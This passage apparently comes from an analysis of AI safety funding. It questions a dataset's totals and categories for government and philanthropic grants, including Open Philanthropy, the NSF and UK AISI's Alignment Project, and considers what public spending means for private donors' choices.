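| EU AI Office | $9.8M | Funding for AI safety |

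The totals make the conclusion look stronger than it is. Several of the government figures are budgets that agencies will spend over years, partly on their own staff. The $177 million figure for Open Philanthropy is the sum of the individual grants that the compiler found, but Open Philanthropy's yearly totals in the same dataset add up to $304.5 million. The dataset has only 79 entries for grants and budgets from all funders, while Coefficient Giving's two funds list 232 grants for 2025 alone.

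Some of the money in government programs comes from private sources. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million. In Britain, UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute later announced another £12 million, along with new partners and the first 60 grants. The project's backers include AI companies and private funders, so the government paid only part of the £27 million.

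Government programs are also large enough that classifying them differently would change the category totals. The dataset lists Britain's initial £100 million, about $125 million, under field-building. But the task force that received the money was set up partly to work on international coordination and regulation, so the grant could also be classified as governance. That would add more than three times the governance money the dataset reports for 2018 and 2020 to 2023 combined. The $96.7 million listed for testing AI models has a similar problem, because about $66 million of it is for the Canadian, Australian and EU programs, and such bodies do more than test models.

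Government spending still matters for judging the donors' choices. If public institutes pay for more testing, a donor can move money from testing to advocacy or AI welfare without reducing total testing. For alignment research, though, the largest private grants are now much bigger than the public programs. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is almost five times the size of the entire Alignment Project.
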